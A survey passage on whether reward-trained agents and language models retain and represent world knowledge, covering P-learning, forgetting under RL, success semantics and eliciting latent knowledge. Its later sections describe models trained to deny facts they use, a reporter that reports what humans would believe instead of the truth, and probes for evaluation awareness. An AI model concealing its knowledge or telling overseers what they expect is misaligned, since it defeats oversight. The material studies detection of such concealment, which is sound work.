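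Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, had already inverted the Bellman equation for one reward in a deterministic world. If the observer knows the reward r(s,a) for each action, the value of the next state must be

$$V(s') = \frac{Q(s,a) - r(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

The observer calculates this number and looks for a state that has it. For "left" in the original building, the number is 0.9/0.9 = 1, which fits both rooms.

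The method therefore requires every state to have a different value. If the smallest gap between two values is δ, the method tolerates Q-value errors smaller than δ/(2/γ + 2). This matches the bound from Letcher and colleagues for a single policy, since a gap of δ in value becomes a gap of γδ in M. Adamczyk tested the method on a 5 by 5 grid with randomly chosen rewards. With precise values, it found the right next state for every state and action. It began to fail as precision fell, but it kept working at lower precision in tasks with larger gaps, as the theorem predicts.

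For continuous states, Adamczyk requires the values of any two states to differ by more than a fixed amount L per unit of distance between them. The error in the recovered state is then less than (1+γ)ε/(γL), where ε is the error in the Q-values. This condition is very restrictive, because a continuous value function over two or more dimensions must give some different states the same value, just as a contour line on a map joins different places at the same height. A continuous value function can meet the condition only if the states lie along a line.

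Adamczyk suggests getting around ties by taking several value functions, listing the states that fit each one, and keeping only the states on every list. The value functions could come from different tasks, policies or discounts. P-learning applies the same idea by using many goals, but it also works in stochastic worlds, where no list of single states would be right.

### Recovering models from trained agents

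Letcher and colleagues tested P-learning on agents whose Q-values came from ordinary training and were only approximate. The simplest tests used Four Rooms, a grid of 68 cells. With deterministic moves and some noise added to the reward, one goal was enough to recover the kernel without error. In a windy version, the agent moved in the chosen direction only half the time and otherwise veered to one side. Policies planned in a model recovered from four goals came within about 1% of the best possible return on new goals. In a third version, four cells teleported the agent to a random cell in the opposite room. With 20 goals, the return came within about 0.1% of the best, although the theorem guarantees success only with 68.

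Planning can succeed with a wrong model, so the windy and teleporting results are limited evidence of faithfulness. They do show that the Q-values contained enough information to plan for goals the agent had not trained on.

The main experiments used continuous states. In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, the state consists of the joints' angles and angular velocities, which determine the position of the fingertip. The researchers trained agents on four goals, each of which required moving the fingertip to within 0.2 of a given point. The extractor was a second neural network that predicted the next state from a state and an action. P-learning adjusted this network until the reward and value at the predicted state agreed with the agent's Q-value for the action.

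The normalised squared error of the agent's Q-values was 0.57, while that of the recovered model was 0.00012. The two numbers measure different quantities, so their ratio means little, but it is surprising that such inaccurate Q-values led to a model good enough for planning. A likely reason is that P-learning depends on the relation between Q-values at successive steps. If an agent underestimates the value of every state far from the goal by 20%, this relation can still hold, because the reward there is zero and both sides of the Bellman equation shrink by the same proportion. Training enforces the relation on real transitions, possibly before the values themselves are accurate.

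Inaccurate Q-values can produce an inaccurate model. Letcher and colleagues prove that, with enough goals, almost any set of Q-values has a unique best-fitting model, including the Q-values of an agent in the middle of training. The model's uniqueness is therefore no evidence that it is accurate. A related method, which also inferred transitions from values learned for many goals, ran into this problem. *World Value Functions* (2022) reports that planning with the inferred transitions at the start of training made learning worse.

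The researchers then used the recovered Reacher model to plan for three new goals: a fingertip position twice as far out as any in training, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of angular velocities. The resulting policies were close to optimal for all three in the real environment. The velocity result is the most striking because the training goals concerned only position. But velocity determines where the arm will be next, so an agent needs it to predict its return. The result therefore doesn't show that agents keep information that never affects their reward.

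Agents that earned more reward also yielded more accurate models. Across 42 network sizes, with ten runs each, the rank correlation between return and model error was −0.98, where −1 would mean that ranking by return exactly reversed the ranking by error. All the agents had the same task and differed only in network size, so the correlation may not hold between agents trained in different ways.

The agents may also have learned from more than four goals. They trained with hindsight experience replay, which reuses an episode as if a place the agent happened to reach had been its goal. In its usual form, this method trains the Q-values on many more goals than the designers chose.

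### What the extractor contributes

For continuous, deterministic worlds with rewards like Reacher's, the theorem requires goals that cover the whole state space, including velocities. Four fingertip goals cover far less than that, so the theorem doesn't explain why the Reacher model was accurate. Some of the accuracy may have come from the extractor.

The extractor predicted the next state by adding a correction to the current state. The correction started close to zero, so the extractor at first predicted almost no change. The extractor was also a smooth function, so it tended to predict similar changes for similar states. Where several next states fit the Q-values equally well, such a network will probably predict the one nearest to the current state. In a simulation of a moving arm, that prediction is usually correct because the arm doesn't move far in one step.

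The geometry of the arm suggests that this happened. The fingertip's position is

$$(\cos\theta_1 + \cos\theta_2,\ \sin\theta_1 + \sin\theta_2),$$

so exchanging the two angles leaves the fingertip where it is. If both joints also respond to their motors in the same way, then exchanging their angles and velocities gives a state with the same value for every fingertip goal. The Q-values of a perfectly trained agent could not distinguish the two, however many such goals it had. An extractor that starts from the current state would still tend to pick the right one, since the other is usually far away.

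In grid worlds, researchers have supplied this kind of information openly. In the windy rooms, Letcher and colleagues restricted the extractor to outcomes in which the agent ended up in its current cell or one of the four next to it. In an earlier paper on the 2022 method, also called *World Value Functions* (2022), some of the inferred transitions were wrong because the values were not yet close to optimal, but the dynamics could still be inferred by considering only neighbouring states. The restriction would not help in the two-room building, because A and B are both next to S.

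Letcher and colleagues examined the same question in MountainCar, a hill-climbing task. They trained one agent on four goals for the car's position and recovered a model with a normalised error of 0.0067. A second agent, trained on four goals for the car's velocity, gave a model with an error of 0.0072. The squared difference between the two models, normalised in the same way, was only 0.00017. By this measure the models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth, or about six and a half times closer in ordinary distance.

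The researchers suggest that agents with very different objectives can encode nearly the same model. This may be true, since position and velocity each affect the other's future, so an agent with either kind of goal has to deal with both. But if the two models' errors had been independent, the squared difference between the models would have been about 0.0067 + 0.0072 = 0.014. The actual figure was about eighty times smaller, so the models must share nearly all of their error. The shared error could have come from the agents' identical network design or training settings, or from P-learning's use of the same kind of extractor and the same starting guess for both.

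A rough calculation suggests that the starting guess explains the low error. Positions in MountainCar run from −1.2 to 0.6, and the car moves at most 0.07 per step. P-learning sampled states evenly from the full range of positions and velocities, so the average squared movement is about 0.07²/3 = 0.0016 and the variance of position is 1.8²/12 = 0.27. A model in which the car never moves would therefore have a position error of about 0.006 after dividing by the variance, roughly the same as the recovered models. Letcher and colleagues don't specify how they normalised their errors. If they divided by the typical size of a movement instead, a motionless model would score about 1, and 0.0067 would be a very good result.

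The recovered models must predict some motion, because a planner could not find a route to any goal in a world where nothing moves. The near-optimal plans in Reacher are therefore better evidence than the normalised errors that the Q-values contributed real information. Comparing each recovered model with one that predicts no motion, and running P-learning on an untrained agent, would show how much they contributed. Starting the extractor from a deliberately wrong guess would also show this, because the parts of the model that the Q-values determine should not change.

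### Where the method does not apply

Letcher and colleagues list several limitations. Their theorems for stochastic worlds with continuous states cover only agents that follow the same policy for every goal, whereas training on several goals is usually meant to make an agent act differently for each. The theorems also don't cover agents that see only part of their surroundings, or agents that learn no Q-values. PPO, for example, doesn't learn a separate value for each action, so the right-hand side of the linear system is missing. Letcher and colleagues also haven't tested P-learning on very large finite environments, where having as many goals as states would be impractical.

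## Do language models keep what they knew when they are trained by reward?

Most of the reward-trained agents described so far started from random parameters, so everything they learned about their environment came from training on the task. Most leading agents in 2026 are language models. Developers first train these to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, then usually train them to imitate good answers, and only then train them by reward. The first stage penalises wrong predictions about any subject in the text, including subjects that will never affect a later reward.

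A reward at the exit gives an agent that starts from random weights no incentive to learn the layout of the two-room building. A language model, however, may have read the building's plans before it was ever rewarded for reaching the exit. The reward gives it no incentive to forget the layout, though side effects of training such as weight decay might still erase it. Branwen conceded that a large pretrained model would probably keep most of its knowledge.

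A language model may not be faithful to the world even before it is trained by reward, since what it learned could be out of date. Whether reward training removes knowledge is a separate question from whether that knowledge was correct.

### Old abilities after new training

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities during later training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting reinforcement learning causes with how much supervised fine-tuning causes, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. They trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, on maths questions, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. The reward depended only on whether the answer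 succeeded, with no penalty for drifting from the original model.

They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming. This comes close to testing whether training by reward removes abilities that don't help earn the reward, because a model can earn every reward for chemistry without being able to write a program.

The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between new and old skills that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning achieved. With reinforcement learning, the new skill improved while performance on the old benchmarks stayed almost the same. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but lost older abilities, most sharply in maths. The researchers found the same contrast when they trained a robot-control model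 to pick up a can and tested it on opening and closing drawers.

### Why reward can leave preferences alone

How much a model forgot depended mainly on how far its answers to the new task had moved from the original model's answers. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the KL divergence,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}\right],$$

where x is a question from the new task, and π₀(y|x) and π(y|x) are the probabilities that the original and trained models give to answer y. The divergence is 0 if the two models always agree. A curve based on it accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image classifier, which the researchers could train until it stopped improving, it accounted for 96%. The size of the changes to the classifier's weights accounted for at most 58%.

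Reinforcement learning changes a model's answers less than supervised training does, because the model trains on answers it already tends to give. Suppose a question has two right answers, a and b. The original model gives a with probability 0.3, b with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer the rest of the time. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps a and b in their original proportion, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. The model is still three times as likely to give a as b, because the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Supervised training on examples that always give b would push the probability of a towards 0, although a is also right.

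Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this kind of training ends at the fully successful policy closest to the original. (Their theorem uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which predicted forgetting in the classifier almost as well, at 93%.) In this ideal case, a distinction that doesn't affect reward survives because nothing in training pushes the model to change it. Real training uses limited samples, which can alter such distinctions. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier and finds that exact reward training avoids a kind of interference that even correct supervised examples can cause. It also finds that using a finite sample of prompts causes some deviation from this result.

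If a model keeps old knowledge because it stays close to the original, supervised training on suitable labels should preserve that knowledge too. For the image classifier, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set of correct labels closest to the original model's predictions. Supervised training on those labels preserved more old knowledge than reinforcement learning did.

### Supervised training can be gentle too

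Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute the idea that learning from a model's own answers is what prevents forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on tool use with different learning rates and batch sizes. A gentler setting scored about 1 point lower on tool use than an aggressive one but kept 9.3 points more on older abilities. In a separate comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, well-tuned supervised training matched GRPO's gain with essentially no loss of other abilities.

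Most of the experiments compared supervised training with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own answers, guided by a copy of itself that has seen the example solution. Self-distillation worked across a wider range of settings, but it still forgot a lot when the settings were aggressive enough. On bar-exam questions, it kept its advantage even after the researchers tuned both methods for retention, losing 5.4 points on older abilities compared with 9.9 for supervised training.

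These results weaken the contrast between the methods without contradicting the finding that reinforcement learning forgets little. They also suggest that, with any method, choosing settings by the new task's score alone can sacrifice a lot of older ability for a small gain. Joshi and colleagues leave open how far this applies to training with automatically checked rewards.

Other work from 2026 mostly suggests that models keep what they knew when trained by reward. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family lost almost none of their ability to follow instructions after further reinforcement learning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's original internal circuits than supervised training did, though the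 model learned the new task more slowly. It also reports that KL divergence alone does not fully predict forgetting.

### How many parameters change?

One proposed explanation for why language models keep what they knew during reinforcement learning is that it leaves most of their parameters unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters stayed the same, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. When the researchers repeated the training but updated only the parameters that had changed the first time, they got almost the same model.

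Much of this apparent lack of change comes from rounding. Many models store their parameters in bfloat16, a number format that rounds away changes smaller than roughly 1/256 of a parameter's size. A parameter of 0.5 stays at 0.5 unless an update moves it by about 0.002. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes the unchanged parameters to this rounding combined with the small learning rates that reinforcement learning needs. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained with a more precise format, performance was identical, but the parameters no longer stayed the same. In a GRPO run that *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) examined, only 0.54% of the high-precision parameters were unchanged after an update.

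Reinforcement learning leaves more parameters unchanged than supervised training does, even when the count allows for rounding. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) made this allowance and found 36% to 92% of parameters unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised training. The best explanation is that reinforcement learning makes smaller changes, many of which are lost when the model is stored. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to training on familiar answers. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of its parameters unchanged, while a preference-learning method trained on unfamiliar answers left about 7% unchanged.

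A count of unchanged parameters doesn't measure retained knowledge, because changing a small share of parameters can still alter what a network computes. The changes that Mukherjee and colleagues found were spread through nearly every layer. Most of their models had also gone through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, and changing few parameters in the second stage could not preserve any knowledge that fine-tuning had already erased.

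Longer training might also change the model more. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the share of unchanged parameters falls as reinforcement learning continues. In one run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed, it levelled off near 80%, and 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's parameters were still unchanged after more than 8,000 steps. Although that was a long run, the figure doesn't show what the model still knew.

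### Distilling a large model into a small one

Branwen expected greater losses when developers distil a large model into a smaller, specialised one. A proof in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* shows why this could happen. If an agent chooses by predicting what each option will lead to, another system can make the same choices with the same probabilities without producing any predictions. If distillation trains the small network only on the choices, the network gets no credit for reproducing the predictions behind them. It might still learn to predict if that is the easiest way to choose correctly.

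Shenfeld and colleagues came close to testing this when they used supervised learning to train a model on the output of a reward-trained one. The student matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between learning the new skill and forgetting. But it already had the old knowledge and only had to keep it, and the experiment did not aim to compress the teacher into a smaller network.

Distillation can change a smaller pretrained model a great deal. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), two smaller models learned from demonstrations by Qwen3-32B. Forgetting was much broader in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, which the paper attributes to Gemma's poorer match with the teacher. On GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark outside its training, the Qwen student outperformed the models trained by reward. *The Path Not Taken* found that turning a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model into a reasoning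 model by distillation left only 2.8% of its parameters unchanged. Reinforcement learning on the resulting model left 36.3% unchanged.

These experiments measure how far a student moved from its own starting point, so they don't test Branwen's prediction about what a student fails to learn from its teacher. To test that, researchers could train a small network from random parameters to copy a large model's behaviour in one job, then ask both models about facts of the environment that the job doesn't require.

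### Two agents that learn consequences

Some developers train a separate component to assess what actions will lead to, instead of relying on whatever knowledge of consequences survives from pretraining. Two papers from late 2026 differ on what that component should predict.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* studies agents that write machine-learning programs. Running a program to get its score can take hours, so the paper introduces ForeCritic, a model trained on 5,000 pairs of programs with known results to predict which of two programs will score higher. On 12,438 held-out pairs it was correct 79.4% of the time, against 54.5% for the same model before this training. Accuracy fell to 71.5% when neither program had appeared in training, and all the pairs came from the same 26 tasks. Adding ForeCritic to three existing agents reduced average task time by a factor of 4.4 to 7.5 while average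 scores stayed about the same or rose, though each agent ran only once per task.

The paper's case against predicting outcomes is that a prediction uses only the information the agent already has. It can't add evidence about which program will win, so the best possible direct judge does at least as well. Predicting can also distract. Suppose a program's log contains one entry for success and ten irrelevant progress entries. The better program succeeds 80% of the time and the worse one 30%, but the progress entries are positive 10% of the time for the better program and 90% for the worse. A crude model that must use one probability for all of a program's entries would settle on

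$$\frac{0.8 + 10 \times 0.1}{11} \approx 0.16 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.3 + 10 \times 0.9}{11} \approx 0.85,$$

and so would prefer the worse program. A more flexible model could give success its own probability and avoid the mistake.

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* takes the opposite approach in text-based household and science tasks, where the only reward comes at the end. In its method, WM-PPO, the agent proposes four actions at each step. A world model predicts the text that would follow each action, and a value function estimates the chance of success from there. Training then makes the most promising action more likely. The method also tries some alternative actions in the real environment, and gives the comparisons more weight when similar ones have proved right. With a similar amount of real experience, agents trained this way succeeded on 87.5%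 of household tasks and 52.9% of science tasks, compared with 63.5% and 39.3% for standard PPO.

| | ForeCritic | WM-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | Which program will score higher | The next observation, then the chance of success |
| What it learns from | Final scores of programs | Every observed step, plus final success |
| Main gain | Fewer slow program runs | More learning from each real step |
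| Main cost | Needs programs with known scores | 2.7 to 3.8 times the GPU-hours of standard PPO |
| What it leaves out | Why a program wins, and by how much | Uncertainty, and any direct prediction beyond one step |

The two results are compatible. The proof compares the best possible judges given the same inputs, while WM-PPO's world model helps an imperfect judge learn from observations as well as from rare rewards. A control in the second paper replaced the world model with a network that valued actions directly. On the clearest comparisons in the science tasks, predicting first picked the successful action 85% of the time, while valuing actions directly did so 76% of the time. The effect on overall success is less certain. The version of WM-PPO that differed from the control only in this respect scored 47.2% on the science tasks and the control scored 46.1%, a gap smaller than the variation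 between runs.

WM-PPO's world model can also predict what will happen next, which ForeCritic can't. In a test on the household tasks, its predictions were exactly right 99.7% of the time when the result followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of the time when an action revealed new objects. However, the trained agent acts without this world model, and the experiments don't establish whether its policy learned the predictions themselves or only which actions they favoured.

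### Lost, unused or unreported

Knowledge can be missing from a network, present without affecting what the agent does, or present without appearing in the agent's answers. Both late-2026 papers illustrate the difference because they train adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen language model. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. Even if the adapted model could no longer answer a question about the building, its original weights would still contain whatever they contained before.

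When all the weights can change, a fall in a benchmark score doesn't show which of these has happened. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the decline came in tests where the model had to write a program, mathematical solution or other answer, while scores on multiple-choice tests stayed fairly stable. Some of the decline may therefore reflect trouble producing a usable answer. But the two kinds of test covered different subjects, so the researchers suggest testing the same abilities in both formats.

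A stable score is more informative, because a model that still answers correctly must still have the relevant information in some form. But the model may not use that information when it acts. A model trained to reach the exit could correctly say that "left" leads to room A, yet choose "left" out of a habit that doesn't depend on knowing which room comes next. The forgetting experiments measure answers on old tasks and success on new ones, but they don't check whether the same knowledge produces both.

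## What can be found out about such an agent's beliefs?

An agent that seeks only the exit of the two-room building has values that fit the true layout, with room A on the left, and the swapped layout equally well. The agent might wrongly expect room B on the left, be undecided and give each room a probability of one half, or represent nothing about which room comes next. In the last case it has no belief about the room, so we can't call it mistaken. The agent walks the same way in all three cases, so the right description depends on what else we accept as evidence of a belief.

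### Beliefs and successful action

One tradition in philosophy, which goes back to Frank Ramsey's work in the 1920s, ties belief to success. Its modern version, success semantics, holds that a belief is true under whatever conditions guarantee that, when it combines with any desire to cause an action, the action satisfies that desire. In *Conditionals*, Mellor and Bradley start from the similar idea that people act to bring about a result because they believe the action will do so, and that they succeed if and only if their beliefs are true.

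The definition covers desires the agent doesn't have yet, so it distinguishes two agents that take the same route. If its designers asked it to reach room A, an agent that plans with the swapped layout would go right and end up in B. Its belief about the layout is therefore false, even while the exit is its only goal. A model-free agent with a table of values for the exit has nothing a new desire could combine with. At most, we can credit it with the true belief that "left" leads to some room next to the exit.

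Success semantics has well-known difficulties. An action usually depends on several beliefs at once, so its success doesn't test any one of them alone. Peter Godfrey-Smith objected in 1996 that if we define a belief's content by success, the belief can't also explain success, though *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* argues that it can. Undecided agents are also a problem. Defenders say that the content of a partial belief is whatever would guarantee success if the agent held the belief fully, but Tang's *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* finds this answer unsatisfactory. *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas, 2018) argues that later revisions of the theory leave problems unsolved.

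Daniel Dennett's intentional stance also starts from behaviour. An observer assumes that a system is rational, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its circumstances, and predicts what it will do. On Dennett's view, if such predictions are reliable, that is all there is to having the beliefs. But while the exit is the agent's only goal, the observer would predict the same walk whether the agent expected A or B. The observer would probably assume that the agent expects the true layout, since that is what it ought to believe. If the agent plans with the swapped one, the observer would miss the mistake we want to find.

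### Beliefs as states inside a network

To find out whether a person thinks P is more likely than Q, you can let them choose between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. A language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money, but researchers can read and edit every number inside it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) therefore look for an internal state that marks claims as true or false and helps determine the model's output. They set four requirements, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

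Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. Coherence requires them to fit together, so that a model that believes "A is on the left" doesn't also believe "A is not on the left". Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. Use requires the model to rely on the decoded state when it produces its output. Researchers can test this by editing the state and checking whether the output changes as it would if the model's belief had changed.

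Meeting one requirement is not enough. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that judged the truth of simple statements with high accuracy, but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had probably learned something that coincided with truth in the original sentences.

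This kind of failure is hard to rule out with a reward-trained agent. Researchers have to check a probe on matters where they expect the agent to be right, which are those its reward depends on, such as the distance to the exit. They then have to trust the probe about the rooms, where they have no such expectation. If the probe reads "B", either the agent is wrong or the probe has stopped working.

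I think the internal account is more useful to an overseer than the behavioural ones, because an overseer wants to know about things the agent's behaviour hasn't yet tested.

### Choices mix beliefs with values

Decision theorists have long tried to recover beliefs from choices. Given enough choices, representation theorems such as Leonard Savage's yield a full set of probabilities and utilities, but the probabilities are unique only if a prize is assumed to be worth the same to the agent in every state of the world. Without that assumption, choices can't separate how likely an agent thinks a state is from how much it values a prize in that state.

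Suppose an agent can't see which layout its building has. It values a bet that pays in the true layout at 0.8 and a bet that pays in the swapped layout at 0.2. It may give the true layout a probability of 0.8 and value the prize at 1 in either. Or it may give each layout a probability of 0.5 and value the prize at 1.6 in the true layout and 0.4 in the swapped one. In general,

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(x,s) \;=\; \sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(x,s)\right],$$

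where u(x,s) is the utility of getting x in state s, and q is any other set of probabilities that is positive wherever p is. Every option keeps its expected utility when we replace p with q and rescale the utilities, so the agent makes the same choices.

In reinforcement learning, the designers know the reward, and Letcher and colleagues rely on this to recover a transition kernel from Q-values. Knowing the reward doesn't necessarily remove the problem, though, because an agent may now pursue something other than the reward that shaped it. In the ten-try test of Richens and colleagues, an optimal agent switches to "at most k" arrivals in room A at k = 7 if the true probability is 0.7. An agent that valued success by that route twice as much would switch at k = 6, since 2 × 0.35 is more than 0.65. An observer who didn't know about this preference would infer a probability of 0.6, even though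 the agent had correctly estimated it at 0.7.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI has a predictor that has learned to forecast accurately what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI carries out sequences whose forecast video looks good to people. Some of those sequences might replace the diamond with a convincing fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor would probably have to represent the swap or the tampering somewhere. The problem is how to extract that information from the predictor.

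The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and to train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in training. The direct translator converts the predictor's own variables into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would say. After a theft too clever for people to notice, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe. If the training labels contain human mistakes, the simulator does better in training because it reproduces them.

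Training on harder cases helps only up to a point. A person could operate the vault, try to fool a colleague who is watching, and then label what really happened. But a simulator that used the same human concepts and reasoned better than the colleague could also get those labels right. It would still miss tampering that depended on physics nobody understands.

Another approach is to penalise complicated reporters, since the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning while the translator needs only a sort of dictionary. However, the dictionary grows with the predictor and could become more complicated than the model of human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising reporters that use variables the predictor computes late, such as the finished video. Their counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody can find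 out. After the tampering, people will believe the diamond is safe whether or not the robber goes on to steal it. A reporter that tracks what people will believe can therefore use earlier variables than one that tracks the diamond itself.

These counterexamples show that the methods could fail in the worst case, and Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works even then. The counterexamples don't show how often the methods would fail in practice.

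The problem assumes that the model knows the answer. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge, but they list conditions that together would make a strong case that a model knows a fact: the fact matters to the model's training loss, some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and the model achieves a lower loss because of that tracking.

The layout of the two-room building fails this test when the exit is the only goal. The diamond passes because the predictor learns from video, and tampering usually affects what the camera shows later. If the AI had instead learned only from people's ratings of what they saw, a real diamond and a perfect fake would have the same value. A value-equivalent model could then treat them as one state, leaving the direct translator with no information about whether the diamond was real.

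### Four agents in the two-room building

To find out what an agent represents, an observer can train a probe, edit the network's activity, ask the agent, or extract a transition kernel from its values. We need many buildings to compare these methods, because in a single building a probe that always answered "A" would always be right. Suppose that "left" leads to A in half the buildings and to B in the rest, that a plan on the wall at S shows which, and that the agents can answer questions in words.

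| What the agent does | Probe at S | Editing the signal | Asking | Extraction from values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction absent: seeks only the exit and ignores the plan | Right half the time | No signal to edit | A guess | Either layout fits |
| Distinction merged: sometimes has to reach A, and follows a lamp that has always marked A's side | Right while lamp and layout agree | Changes the route | Right while lamp and layout agree | Right while lamp and layout agree |
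| Present but unused: seeks only the exit, but records the plan | Right | Leaves the route unchanged | May be right | Either layout fits |
| Used but misreported: sometimes has to reach A, follows the plan and denies knowing the layout | Right | Changes the route | A false denial | The true layout |

When the agent doesn't represent the distinction, each method can still seem to find it. Suppose the plan consists of two symbols, and "left" leads to A if they match. A network might record each symbol without comparing them. A powerful probe could then compare them itself and predict the layout perfectly. A linear probe couldn't, because it can get at most three of the four combinations of symbols right. A useful check is to give the same probe the raw image, as Zhang did with the Atari games.

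Questions have a similar weakness. An agent that ignored the plan while walking might read it to answer, and so gain the knowledge the question was meant to detect. Without a plan to read, the agent might still confidently reply "room A" and be right half the time. Extraction can also return a guess, because when the exit is the only goal, P-learning's answer about the rooms comes from the observer's starting guess.

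The merged case is harder to catch because all the methods give the same result. Only buildings where the lamp doesn't match the layout would expose the error. The human simulator presents the same problem as the lamp, because "the diamond is there" and "people would think it is there" coincide in every training example.

If the distinction is present but unused, a successful probe may lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the agent goes left because it expects to reach A. An edit that leaves the route unchanged corrects this mistake, but may lead the researcher to conclude, also wrongly, that the information isn't there. Edits can also mislead because the network holds a second copy of the information that the edit missed, or because a large edit disturbs the network so badly that the route changes for unrelated reasons. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use, this agent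 would have no belief about the rooms. The probe could still help someone who wants to avoid waking a person in room B.

With the agent that denies what it knows, the direct question is the method that fails. Most recent experiments concern agents of this sort.

### Recovering what a model doesn't state

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained language models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One set of models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Another followed instructions hidden in a code, and a third gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender while denying that they knew the user's gender. The researchers confirmed that the models used these facts about as well as ordinary models that were given the facts directly.

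A smaller language model, the auditor, then had to guess each secret. Its guesses generally improved when it also received words or features decoded from the secret-keeper's internal activity. The same kind of information from the original model, which had never learned the secret, didn't help, except slightly with the coded instructions, which that model could partly decipher. This is good evidence that the decoded information reflected what the secret-keeper had learned in training.

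Reading internal activity worked less well when someone asked the model for the secret directly. The model could refuse without recalling the secret, so there was often nothing to decode. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the model wasn't using the information at the time. Having the model continue a text someone else had begun worked better, with success rates above 90% for the coded instructions and the user's gender.

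In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to explain a model's internal activity in words. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study. It receives some of that model's activity and a question, such as what secret word the model is keeping, and answers in ordinary language. It was trained on about a million examples, in which it answered questions about a model's instructions, classified texts, and predicted the words before or after the ones whose activity it received. None of these examples included activity from a model with a secret.

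| Task | Activation oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the coded instruction | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method of reading activity |
| Name the secret word | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method of reading activity |
| Recall facts about invented people, open models | about 14% | about 5% without oracle training |
| Recall facts about invented people, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 35% | About the same with less varied oracle training |

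The tests with invented people check whether an oracle merely reconstructs the text the model has just read. Karvonen and colleagues first taught models facts such as a person's favourite food, then gave the oracle activity from a prompt that contained only the person's name, so its right answers must have come from what the model had learned. But the models, when asked directly, answered more than 80% of open questions about these people correctly. When a model isn't concealing anything, asking it can work much better than reading its activity.

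An oracle can also fail to express a concept that is present in the activity it reads, a distinction drawn in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026). Fluent errors are a bigger danger for an overseer. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when they have little evidence. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), a test on safety tasks found about half of the oracles' free-text answers too generic to check, and an oracle's stated confidence is almost no guide to whether it is right. One remedy the paper describes is to sample several answers and keep only those that agree often enough. This removes erratic guesses, but not wrong answers that the oracle gives repeatedly.

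Researchers already use oracles to ask about beliefs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in deployment. The paper presents the options in both orders, because an oracle may favour the last one. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses an oracle that reads every layer of a model and answers questions about a transcript.

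In every experiment with numerical results, the researchers planted the knowledge first, so they knew it was there to find. They planted it by supervised training on examples, and Cywiński and colleagues warn that secrets that emerge from longer training with reinforcement learning may be more spread out and harder to read. In an early version of their study, training on the secret alone left such obvious traces that reading the model's activity looked unrealistically effective. We can therefore learn more from these experiments about agents that misreport what they use than about agents that never learned the distinction.

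### Giving the agent a reason to know

If the agent does not represent the distinction, a better probe or oracle will not recover it. The designers have to change the training. They can add goals or prediction losses, or train the agent to predict the variables that overseers care about.

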